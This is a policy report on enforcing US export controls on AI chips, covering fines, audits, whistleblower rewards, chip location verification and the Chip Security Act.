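The maximum civil fine is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. For AI servers, twice the transaction value is usually greater. The servers in the failed Thai order averaged about $227,000 each, so the maximum fine for even one would be about $453,000.

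Suppose a trader illegally sells $100 million worth of servers and gains $50 million. The maximum fine is $200 million. If *p* is the chance of paying it, a trader who cares only about money will be deterred when:

*p* × $200 million > $50 million, or *p* > 25%

| Gain on a $100 million sale | Break-even chance, fine of twice the value | Break-even chance, fine of four times the value |
|---|---|---|
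| $10 million | 5% | 2.5% |
| $25 million | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| $50 million | 25% | 12.5% |
| $100 million | 50% | 25% |

Traders are less likely to pay a fine than to get caught. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators and journalists have found 25 percent of smuggled computing power. At that rate, even if every scheme they found ended in a maximum fine, paid in full, traders would only break even. If BIS won half of those cases and collected the fine in half of its wins, the chance of paying would be about 6 percent, and the fine would have to be eight times the value of the sale for traders to break even.

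The calculation hardly matters for a shell company, because one with $1 million in the bank cannot pay a larger penalty, whatever the legal maximum. Its owners may fear criminal sentences of up to 20 years in prison, but only if the United States can have them arrested.

An established server maker is closer to the first row of the table. If it makes an ordinary profit of $10 million on the sale, a 5 percent chance of the maximum fine is enough to make the sale unprofitable on average, even without the risk of losing its export privileges. Fines therefore work best against companies that have the least reason to smuggle on purpose. They could still push those companies to check their customers more carefully, but the knowledge standard limits this effect. BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence that a company knew of a violation (Grunewald 2025, *A Whistleblower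 Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*).

### Record penalties, but not for smugglers

After its $324 million in penalties for 2025, BIS reached a $252 million settlement in February 2026 with Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, over illegal exports to a company on the Entity List. Peters (2026) called this the second-largest stand-alone penalty in BIS's history, after Seagate's, and the maximum the law allowed. If BIS set the penalty at twice the value of the exports, they were worth about $126 million. In June, the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for shipping sensors and software to Huawei without a license (Evertiq, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei*, 2026).

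Like Cadence, which settled in 2025, both are large companies with assets and reputations to protect. None of the three cases involved resellers smuggling AI chips, so they are weak evidence that BIS could collect from the traders at the end of a long supply chain.

Peters wants Congress to raise the maximum and points out that the law on arms exports allows about $1.2 million per violation. A House bill from November 2025 would match that amount and raise the alternative maximum from twice to four times the value of the transaction, according to Congressman Keith Self's office in *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025). Only the second change would matter much for large chip sales, cutting the break-even chance in the example from 25 to 12.5 percent. Legislation to raise fines was still pending when CSIS published *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export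 Control Penalties* (2026) in September.

### Checking who owns the customer

Sellers typically collect a customer's name, address, incorporation date and financial statements. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that sellers also identify the customer's parent companies, the people who ultimately own it, its top executives, and the address where it will use the chips. Commercial software could then search company records for links to organizations on US restriction lists. The seller would sign a standard form confirming the results and file it with BIS.

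Duties like these have precedents. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes a rule, introduced after Huawei obtained TSMC chips through intermediaries, that makes chip factories such as TSMC look more closely at the companies whose designs they manufacture. Factories must also send BIS quarterly reports on some of those customers. Morgan Lewis (2026) reports that the January 2026 policy on sales to China requires importers there to vet their own customers and remote users.

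Ownership data would be most useful against a buyer with a hidden Chinese parent, like the one in the Singapore example. It would be less useful against a buyer like Hao Global, which belonged to a man in Texas. A search of the company's ownership might have found nothing alarming, and its lack of assets was a better clue. The databases can also be incomplete or out of date. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness "medium", meaning a sophisticated buyer could get around it.

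They also propose having outside auditors confirm that sellers did the checks. BIS's software would compare the auditors' reports with licenses and shipping records, and flag any large customer without a report. This would help catch sellers who leave out a customer they want to hide, but only if the sale appears in those records.

But auditing paperwork works only if the paperwork is accurate. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that end-use certificates are the buyer's own statements, and that a buyer planning to divert chips will not admit it. An auditor who checked only whether the seller had a signed certificate would have approved the $170 million Thai order.

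A customer check also does not cover later resales. Grunewald and Fist therefore propose requiring companies to tell BIS within a month when more than 100 controlled computers change location or owner abroad (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). If each computer held eight chips, a company could still move 800 chips without reporting them. But BIS would have a database of large resales, which it has never had for most countries.

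Nvidia's testimony to Congress in December 2026 illustrates the limits of relying on sellers. Jensen Huang told senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled" with Nvidia's chips inside, but maintained that the company had complied with the controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In a House interview two days earlier, he had denied having a role in critical vetting procedures (Schifrin, 2026, *'Willful blindness'*). A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia (Gioino, 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*). If the letters contained specific warnings, Nvidia would find it much harder to argue that it did not know.

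### Hiring auditors to count the chips

Auditors could inspect the chips themselves instead of the seller's files. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes requiring importers of certain goods to hire a BIS-accredited audit firm. The auditor would visit the importer's data centers at random, verify the number of servers, examine a few closely, and report signs of a violation to BIS. Accounting firms, inspection companies and chip manufacturers could apply to do the work.

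BIS could make an audit a condition of a license, or let buyers who hire an auditor import chips without a license. The second option would give buyers a reason to hire an auditor, since they would avoid the wait for a license, which averaged 62 days in 2025.

Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price. That is about $3,000 for each of the 840 inspections, which seems plausible for a local inspector who spends a day at each site but low for one who has to fly in.

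The estimate also depends on most chips being in large data centers. In six months the auditors would make 420 visits, which is enough if a few hundred sites hold nearly all of the million chips. But in the invented chain of 1,200 servers, 300 companies ended up owning 9,600 chips. At that ratio, a million chips would have about 31,000 owners, and the auditors would reach just over 1 percent of them in 420 visits.

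Where chips are concentrated, auditors have an advantage over BIS. They could enter a data center in Malaysia under a contract with its owner, without waiting for an export control officer to arrange a visit through the embassy. The number of auditors would also grow with the number of chips, because importers would pay for them. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that BIS could run the program with 6 to 14 full-time staff.

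Audits, like BIS's own inspections, would miss chips that a smuggler diverted before they reached any site on the list, and servers that the exporter had misdescribed.

### An auditor who needs the customer's business

Independent audits may be unreliable because the importer would choose and pay the auditor. An auditor who reports a missing server may lose that client and scare off others. Auditors can also charge less if they just count boxes and ask few questions.

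Evidence from other industries suggests that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors is a serious problem. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire the firms that audited their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues changed this for some factories. Auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Auditors under the old system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Those under the new system reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

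In *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, Palmarozzo (2023) compared four ways a global clothing brand obtained auditors for its suppliers and found that the brand's own employees recorded more violations than outside auditors. This does not mean that Nvidia's employees should inspect Nvidia's customers, because the incentives differ. A clothing brand worried about its reputation wants to learn about abuses at a supplier, but a chipmaker that reports a customer may lose billions of dollars in sales. Nvidia has yet to publish its latest count of Megaspeed's chips, for example.

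Grunewald answers that BIS would accredit the auditors, approve their inspection plans and penalize any firm that failed to carry out its plan. These safeguards would deter auditors from skipping visits. They would be less effective against an auditor that made every visit but deliberately avoided finding problems, because it would have followed its plan.

BIS could keep importers from picking lenient auditors by using the approach tried in Gujarat. It could assign the auditors itself, pay them from a common fund financed by importers' fees, and send its own officers to repeat some inspections. Repeating 5 percent of 840 visits a year would mean 42 repeat inspections, which one team could do in about four weeks, plus travel, at two sites a day.

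The timing of audits also matters. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Commerce Department require "periodic on-site audits" as one of several options. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that periodic audits aren't necessarily random, and that an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditor arrives. The Super Micro case supports that objection, since the defendants allegedly had time to set up replicas.

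### Putting money down before the sale

BIS could make it easier to collect from a shell company by requiring buyers of AI chips to post a surety bond before delivery. Under the bond, an insurer or similar firm would promise to pay if the chips went to China. US customs already requires most commercial importers to post bonds covering the duties and fines they may owe.

With a $200 million bond on the $100 million sale, BIS could collect the maximum fine even if the buyer had no other assets. The insurer would pay BIS and then try to recover the money from the buyer, so it would have a reason to investigate the buyer before issuing the bond. It would probably refuse to cover an unknown trading firm without a large cash deposit.

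A bond would not help BIS discover that the chips were gone. The trader in the example would gain $50 million, so the chance of losing a $200 million bond would still have to exceed 25 percent to deter the trader, and the chance of losing a $100 million bond would have to exceed 50 percent. The bond's terms could make discovery more likely by requiring the buyer to show the chips to an auditor every six months to keep the bond in force. BIS would then not have to prove where missing chips went. If honest inspections made losing the bond nearly certain when chips were missing, even a $60 million bond would outweigh the gain.

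The price could be a problem. If an insurer charged 1 percent of the bond's value a year, the $200 million bond would cost $2 million a year, or 2 percent of the price of the servers. That is 400 times Grunewald's estimate for audits. Small and new companies would pay more or fail to get a bond. BIS would also need rules to transfer the obligation to the new owner in a lawful resale. Insurers would probably contest large claims in court.

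### Paying insiders to talk

Most of these methods do little to help investigators find a scheme that looks legitimate on paper, but someone who packs the servers, forges the invoices or notices an empty warehouse can help them find it.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which senators from both parties introduced in April 2025, would pay such people. According to IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, anyone whose original information led to penalties above $1 million could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fine. The maximum fine on the $100 million sale would therefore bring a reward of $20 million to $60 million. Informants could stay anonymous, foreigners would qualify, and BIS would have to decide within 60 days whether a report was credible. Fines would fund the program.

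The model is a program at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. After insiders exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds, the brokerage paid $415 million and three informants shared $83 million. IAPS credits the program with helping generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade.

Rewards should work best against large schemes, because more people know about them. If each of ten people had an independent 5 percent chance of exposing a scheme, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. With three people, it would be 14 percent. These figures are rough because real conspirators influence one another, but making thousands of replica servers must have involved quite a few people. There is also some evidence that people in the trade will talk without a reward. Singapore's arrest of three people in early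 2025 over $390 million worth of servers followed an anonymous tip, according to IAPS.

The program's main weakness is again shell companies, because the informant gets nothing if BIS cannot collect a fine. Grunewald (2025) calls this the most notable concern about the bill. Many potential informants work for the small resellers in Singapore or Malaysia that are hardest to fine. A fixed payment for each diverted server that investigators recover, funded by other companies' fines, would give these people a reason to report.

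Other objections are easier to answer. People who staged a violation to collect the reward would lose money, because they would owe the whole fine and get back at most 30 percent. To deter false tips, the SEC makes informants swear that their information is true and bans those who file frivolous reports. BIS might pursue fines to fund itself, so IAPS proposes limiting the money to rewards and the program's running costs. Too many tips could still overwhelm agents who already carry 23 cases each, unless BIS used some of that money to hire people to review tips.

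Existing rewards for tips cover only some export violations. A Treasury program pays for tips on money laundering and sanctions violations, but not for tips on export violations without a clear link to either. The Justice Department has extended its own pilot rewards program to corporate sanctions offenses and to trade and customs fraud, according to Miller & Chevalier.

### Renting computing power instead of selling chips

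BIS could avoid long chains of resellers by allowing chip sales in risky countries only to approved data-center operators. Other companies there would rent computing power from those operators. BIS's voluntary Validated End User program already offers data centers a version of this.

The operator would pay for security, record-keeping and inspections, and would lose its approval if chips disappeared. Most of the 423 sales in the invented chain would no longer happen, and auditors could concentrate on a few large sites. The approval standards would have to be demanding, because a scheme that approved operators for their size might well have let Megaspeed in.

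Even an honest operator could rent to the wrong customer. In February 2026, before the new data-center license requirement, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted organizations. A bill in Congress would also bring some foreign use of computers in the United States under export controls, and the institute expects cloud companies to need stronger customer checks as a result.

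Auditors could check how much computing power each customer had used. Avellar and Grunewald suggest multiplying a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the number of chips and the time they ran. For example, a customer that ran 1,000 H100s for 30 days at 40 percent of their peak speed would have performed about 10^24 operations. Auditors could estimate this from billing records without seeing the customer's data. But a customer could divide the work among five operators, each of which would see only a fifth of it. To detect this, operators would have to share information about suspicious customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

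### What happens to small buyers

Each of these duties costs a small company proportionally more. At $3,000 a visit, one inspection a year would add about 1.3 percent to the price of a single $227,000 server, but less than 0.001 percent to a $500 million purchase. Small firms also have less expertise. A researcher quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025) described the small and medium-sized companies involved in trade with Russia as "much more ill-equipped to understand due diligence".

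There is little direct evidence on how much customer checks and audits cost companies. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed American technology exporters through three industry associations and received 31 substantive responses, but the survey was about licensing.

Exempting small orders would spare honest buyers, but smugglers could use the exemption too. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company in many countries import up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a license. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposed lowering the limit to 200 in the riskier countries, because smugglers can set up a shell company in hours or days for as little as a few thousand dollars. To buy 10,000 H100s in a year, a smuggler would have needed six companies under the 1,700 limit and 50 under the 200 limit. At $3,000 each, 50 companies would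 cost $150,000, compared with about $250 million for the chips. The lower limit would help mainly because 50 companies are harder to run without sharing a director, address or bank account that ownership software could find.

Strict rules for everyone would push sales toward the largest companies. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a discussion of the 2025 rule, one speaker said that approved-operator status would make things easier for the big American cloud companies. A few large owners would be much easier to audit than thousands of small ones, and they have far more to lose from a violation. But foreign governments may not want their companies to depend on Amazon, Microsoft and Google. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warns that countries could slowly move away from US control as they build alternatives. BIS might also hesitate to withdraw approval from an operator that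 hospitals, banks and government offices in several countries relied on.

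## Can chips report where they are?

A chip that is running and connected to the internet can provide evidence of its location without anyone visiting the data center. A trusted computer at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a fast reply means the chip is nearby.

### From a random number to a distance

Advanced AI chips each contain a unique secret key. Chipmakers use it for attestation, in which a chip proves that it is genuine. Avellar and Grunewald explain how the same feature could help to locate a chip, using trusted "landmark" servers in or near the main data-center hubs:

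1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the result.
3. The server stops the timer and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The number has to be random so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and the signature keeps another computer from answering in the chip's place. The timer runs on the landmark server because a chip's owner could tamper with a clock in the data center.

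Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so the chip can be no farther away than half the distance the signal could cover in the measured time. For a reply that takes 5 milliseconds:

200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km

The chip is usually much closer than that, because the 5 milliseconds also include the time to sign the number and delays from network equipment and any bends in the cable.

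If the landmark server is in Singapore, a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to respond.

| Round trip | Greatest possible distance | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | Singapore, southern Malaysia or nearby parts of Indonesia |
| 5 ms | 500 km | As above, or as far away as Kuala Lumpur |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | Most of Southeast Asia, and just possibly Hainan, China's southernmost province |
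| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Anywhere from Singapore to Shenzhen |

A 5-millisecond reply therefore rules out China but does not prove that the chip is in Singapore. Moving it across the strait to Johor, in Malaysia, might change the round trip by a fifth of a millisecond, which ordinary network delays can hide. That move has often needed a license since November 2026.

A second server helps when the places are farther apart. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from the chip within 1 millisecond, the chip is no more than 100 km from that city and must be in Malaysia. The closer a server is to China, the faster the reply must be to rule China out. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out China only if the reply took less than about 1.4 milliseconds.

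### Why a slow reply proves little

A chip in Singapore can take 30 milliseconds to answer because the network is busy or the traffic takes a roundabout route, and a chip in Shenzhen could take the same time. The response time sets a maximum distance to the chip but no minimum, so a slow reply neither confirms that the chip is where it should be nor proves that it is somewhere else.

A slower response can still be a useful lead. If 800 chips have responded within 2 milliseconds for six months and then all begin to take 30, somebody should ask the owner what changed. The owner may have switched internet providers, which a few more tests or a visit should confirm.

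Satellite positioning signals are weak inside buildings and fairly easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that timing a chip's replies is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to help enforce export controls.

Timing can be falsified too. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could hide a chip's location by lengthening the signal's route, or make the chip seem closer by using unusually fast connections. Anyone who took control of a landmark server could falsify the times directly. If someone copied a chip's secret key, another computer could answer from an approved address.

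The speed of light limits how much closer a faster connection can make a chip appear. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km per millisecond, so a reply with a 5-millisecond round trip can't come from more than 750 km away, whatever equipment the owner buys. A system that calculates distance from the speed of light can still tell Singapore from Shenzhen, and it is harder to fool than one that assumes typical internet speeds, which are much slower.

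How much protection a chip needs depends on who is trying to cheat. Ansari distinguishes between commercial companies, well-funded private groups and governments, and argues that the goal should be hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, since no hardware is completely tamper-proof. A reseller with a rented office probably couldn't extract a key from a modern chip, but a Chinese government laboratory might.

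### Nvidia's own software

Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have already built a basic version of the system for Nvidia's H100. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, also cites demonstrations on H100s. A demonstration on chips whose operators cooperate shows that the timing works, but not that it would withstand someone determined to fool it.

Nvidia has gone further with Fleet Intelligence, software it announced in December 2025 as an optional service to help data centers monitor the temperature, power use and performance of their chips. The customer installs a program that sends this information to Nvidia's cloud. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system also estimates location, partly from how long messages take to travel, and covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. By comparison,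 Megaspeed alone reportedly imported 136,000.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the tool is free and that the requirement is part of a wider compliance push. Nvidia will also check sites in person, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026).

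The requirement covers companies like Megaspeed, but it would not have applied to Janford Realtor or Hao Global, which did not claim to be foreign cloud companies. Nvidia would presumably enforce it mainly by cutting off supplies to operators that refuse, which would do little to deter one that plans to sell its servers and close.

Support also varies by chip:

| Chip generation | Examples | Works with Fleet Intelligence? | Attestation in Fleet Intelligence? |
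|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Not listed | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Nvidia's newest | Yes | Yes |

The list of supported generations comes from Nvidia. The gap matters because most of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, by Epoch AI's estimate. For those chips, Fleet Intelligence can collect data from the server but cannot confirm cryptographically that the data comes from a particular genuine chip. Blackwell's attestation is stronger than that of older generations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. But the H100 demonstrations suggest that Nvidia could do more with Hopper chips than Fleet Intelligence does now.

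### Costs compared with inspections

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip, would cost under $1 million. A network of landmark servers would cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, the servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 a year per chip, compared with a chip price of tens of thousands of dollars.

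The low end matches Grunewald's estimate for auditing a million chips. But auditors have to make more visits as the number of chips grows, while the same landmark servers can time many more replies. At that rate, auditing five million chips would cost $12.5 million a year, as much as the most expensive server network.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made a more thorough comparison by simulating more than 10 million combinations of assumptions about costs and smuggling. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies, one of the researchers told Tavenner. The team also judged five kinds of location check by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only inspections and timed replies met all four criteria.

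BIS may still need to inspect chips despite CSET's result, because a system that finds many chips per dollar can miss the ones that never go online.

### Chips in boxes, offline or already in China

A landmark server cannot locate a chip until the chip is installed, turned on and connected to a network. Before then, the system cannot distinguish servers in a Singapore warehouse from servers on a truck to Shenzhen. The servers in the Super Micro case may never have run at the address in the paperwork.

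BIS and other agencies can also track some of these shipments with hidden devices. *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (Reason, August 2025) relayed a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put trackers in shipments they considered likely to go to China. These trackers work during the journey, when timed replies are useless, but officials must first suspect a shipment and get access to it.

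Some honest owners also keep their chips offline. A defense ministry or a hospital may run sensitive work on a network with no outside connection, so its chips would need inspections instead of location reports.

The method would also do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have already taken into China. Their owners have no reason to install new firmware or let the chips contact an American server. If a chip needed the update to keep working well, some owners might install it, but they could instead keep using the old version.

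Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that even an accurate location does not show who is renting the chip. Timed replies would therefore do little to help BIS enforce the November 2026 license requirement for data centers with Chinese customers.

### A registry of chips and owners

A missing reply is hard to interpret if nobody knows which chips should be online. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose that BIS keep a central registry with the serial number, owner and approved location of every controlled chip. Sellers would update it after each lawful resale.

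The registry could also set a deadline for each chip's first response to a landmark server. If the chips in the Super Micro case had supported the system and the deadline had been 30 days after delivery, those in the servers that left for China by mid-May 2025 would have been overdue by about mid-June, two months before Super Micro's audit. That would have been too late to recover those servers, but perhaps early enough to delay the customer's next order.

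The replicas in the warehouse could have fooled an inspector who reads labels, but they would not have passed this check, because a dummy server has no secret key. If the smugglers had instead passed the messages to the real chips in China, the replies would have taken at least 26 milliseconds longer.

A registry would also shorten investigations. If one of the 1,200 servers from the earlier example turned up in China, BIS could look up its last registered owner instead of reconstructing up to four sales. An owner who had secretly sold the server would still be listed as its owner and would have to explain where it went.

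But this works only if sellers abroad report their sales. Avellar and Grunewald want the registry to cover re-exports but acknowledge that some resellers and governments may not cooperate. BIS could start with manufacturers' serial numbers and the first customers, then add later owners as they apply for licenses. Chips sold through small resellers would be the last to get reliable entries.

### Asking for a chip back

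The registry would also supply the serial numbers for random return requests, which would give an owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chosen chips to a US embassy. These requests would work even for chips that are offline or still in their boxes and so cannot send timed replies.

BIS could lend owners spare chips while it examined theirs. It could start in just a few places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Each office would need secure storage and a way to spot a genuine chip with another chip's serial number attached.

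Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of mail-in inspections "high", but CSET found them insufficiently secure. The deadline does look like a weak point, because a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so someone could carry a chip back in time. Requiring owners to use an established courier, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, would make this harder to hide, but the courier could still collect the chip in Singapore after it had arrived from China.

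The trick is much harder when the smuggler has already sold the servers, because the smuggler would have to persuade the buyer in China to take a chip out of a working machine and send it abroad, and BIS could ask for a different one the next month. Random returns therefore seem better suited to catching resellers than to catching a Chinese company that controls both the official site and the secret one.

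### The Chip Security Act, 2025 to 2026

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require security features on exported AI chips so that officials could detect diversion. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

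The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from that July, gave companies more options. It allowed on-site audits, timed replies, other methods that Commerce approved, or certificates from American companies that kept control of their chips. A company could therefore comply without any chip contacting a landmark server. The certificate option resembles the exception for American companies in the November 2026 rule, and it would need the same care to keep shell companies from using it.

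Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. The committee's version gave Commerce up to a year after enactment to introduce the requirement. Rehman notes that the original bill had shorter deadlines and suspects industry pressure lengthened them.

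Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By July, sources expected it to go into a package of Senate amendments, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed on December 3.

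The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defense bill on December 8. That day, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the House defense bill included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. The bill was not yet law. If the president signs it this month and the final version keeps the one-year deadline, the requirement could start as late as December 2027.

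### Objections from Nvidia

Nvidia's public slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by an AI safety advocacy group, replies that the bill forbids such features. But the sentence it quotes says only that the law should not be read as *requiring* a kill switch or anything else that might hinder a chip's performance. Still, neither signing a random number nor timing the reply requires a kill switch.

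In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that tracking is feasible, because it estimates location and Nvidia now requires some customers to use it.

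Security is the more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that new location features could give attackers a way into the chips, including those that American allies use. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) makes a similar argument and adds that putting the bill in the defense package has limited debate.

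The security risk depends largely on how chipmakers build the feature. A small, separate function that can only sign a number would add little risk, since attestation already lets chips do something similar. A program with wide access to the server would be a more attractive target, especially if attackers could use one flaw against data centers around the world. Commerce could reduce the risk by asking outside experts to test the firmware before requiring it.

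### Privacy, sales and China

A foreign buyer might accept a timed reply but object to the rest of Fleet Intelligence. The reply shows that a particular chip is online and roughly how far away it is. Data on power use and performance could reveal how busy a company is and when it is running a large job. A bank in Kuala Lumpur could reasonably refuse to send that data to an American supplier when the export controls only require the chip's location.

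CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls would weaken trust in American technology abroad. Buyers could turn to Chinese chips, though these are still a poor substitute for many uses. The CAIS Action Fund argues that sales could rise instead, because BIS could approve more exports if it knew where the chips were. That argument would be more convincing if BIS offered something specific in return, such as faster licenses for operators whose chips regularly report their location. Otherwise, honest customers would face a new requirement without any reduction in licensing delays.

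China's government has objected on security grounds. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 and pointed to American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

American officials have little reason to worry about the privacy of someone using a smuggled chip. But a requirement that all exported AI chips report their location would also cover the H200s that BIS now licenses for sale in China. Chinese regulators could tell companies not to buy them, in which case Nvidia would lose legal sales and Huawei might benefit. Commerce could let those buyers use audits instead, although China has often restricted American inspections too.

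### Who would answer the alerts

Avellar and Grunewald expect companies such as Nvidia and AMD to run the landmark servers, so the chipmaker would probably see an alert first. It could rule out network problems and ask the operator for an explanation. As introduced, the Chip Security Act also required exporters to tell BIS about credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS.

Many alerts would have innocent causes. If chips failed at the American supercomputing center's replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, about 4,500 out of a million would permanently disappear annually. Owners could report failed chips to the registry, but smugglers could file false reports, so someone would have to ask for the broken hardware. Investigations should start with entire servers or rooms that go silent together, because chips usually fail one at a time and smugglers sell them in bulk.

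An auditor could follow up by video before traveling. Avellar and Grunewald describe a walkthrough in which the auditor tells an employee with a camera which racks to open, and asks the employee to hold up a code to show that the video is live. These unpredictable requests make it harder to fake the walkthrough with a recording or AI-generated video. But CSET did not find video secure enough to rely on, so the auditor would still need to inspect the site in person if a large gap remained unexplained.

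Since Nvidia has a commercial reason not to report its customers, BIS could receive the alerts at the same time as Nvidia or have an independent organization run some of the landmark servers. BIS would then need enough staff to respond while the chips could still be traced.

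## What resources would BIS need?

For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to nearly double BIS's budget, from $235 million to $450 million. Most of the increase would go to the enforcement unit. In July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the unit's budget would rise from $122 million to $301 million and its funded positions from 299 to 669. The number of officials stationed abroad would rise from 25 to 65.

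### What the new positions are for

| New positions | Number | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Special agents, including 40 export control officers abroad | 290 | $151.9 million, with the support staff |
| Enforcement support specialists | 23 | Included above |
| Enforcement analysts | 57 | About $27 million |
| Engineers and technical experts, in the licensing unit | 38 | $11.7 million |
| Staff for import investigations | 40 | $20 million |
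| Total | 448 | About $211 million |

The staff numbers come from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) and Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, and the costs come from Kessler and Mondaq. The figure for analysts is the enforcement unit's $179 million increase minus the $151.9 million.

The 1,077 positions in BIS's request are the total for the whole bureau. Of these, 448 are new, which leaves 629 that already had funding.

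The 290 new agents include the 40 overseas officers, although Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg list the officers after the agents as if they were additional. The 290 agents, 23 support specialists and 57 analysts account for the full increase of 370 positions, from 299 to 669. Export control officers are special agents, so BIS would have 250 more agents at home and 40 more abroad.

The 40 import investigators would work on Section 232 cases, not on tracing chips. In these cases, BIS examines whether imports such as steel or drones threaten national security, and the president can respond with tariffs.

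### What Congress has done

The administration also asked for a large increase in fiscal 2026 and got much less. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* sought $303 million, enough for 193 more agents, 18 more officers abroad and 19 engineers. Export Compliance Daily reported that a House committee bill matched that figure. Its *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025) put the Senate committee's offer at $211 million. The final amount was $235 million, and BIS got about 52 of the 226 new enforcement positions it had wanted.

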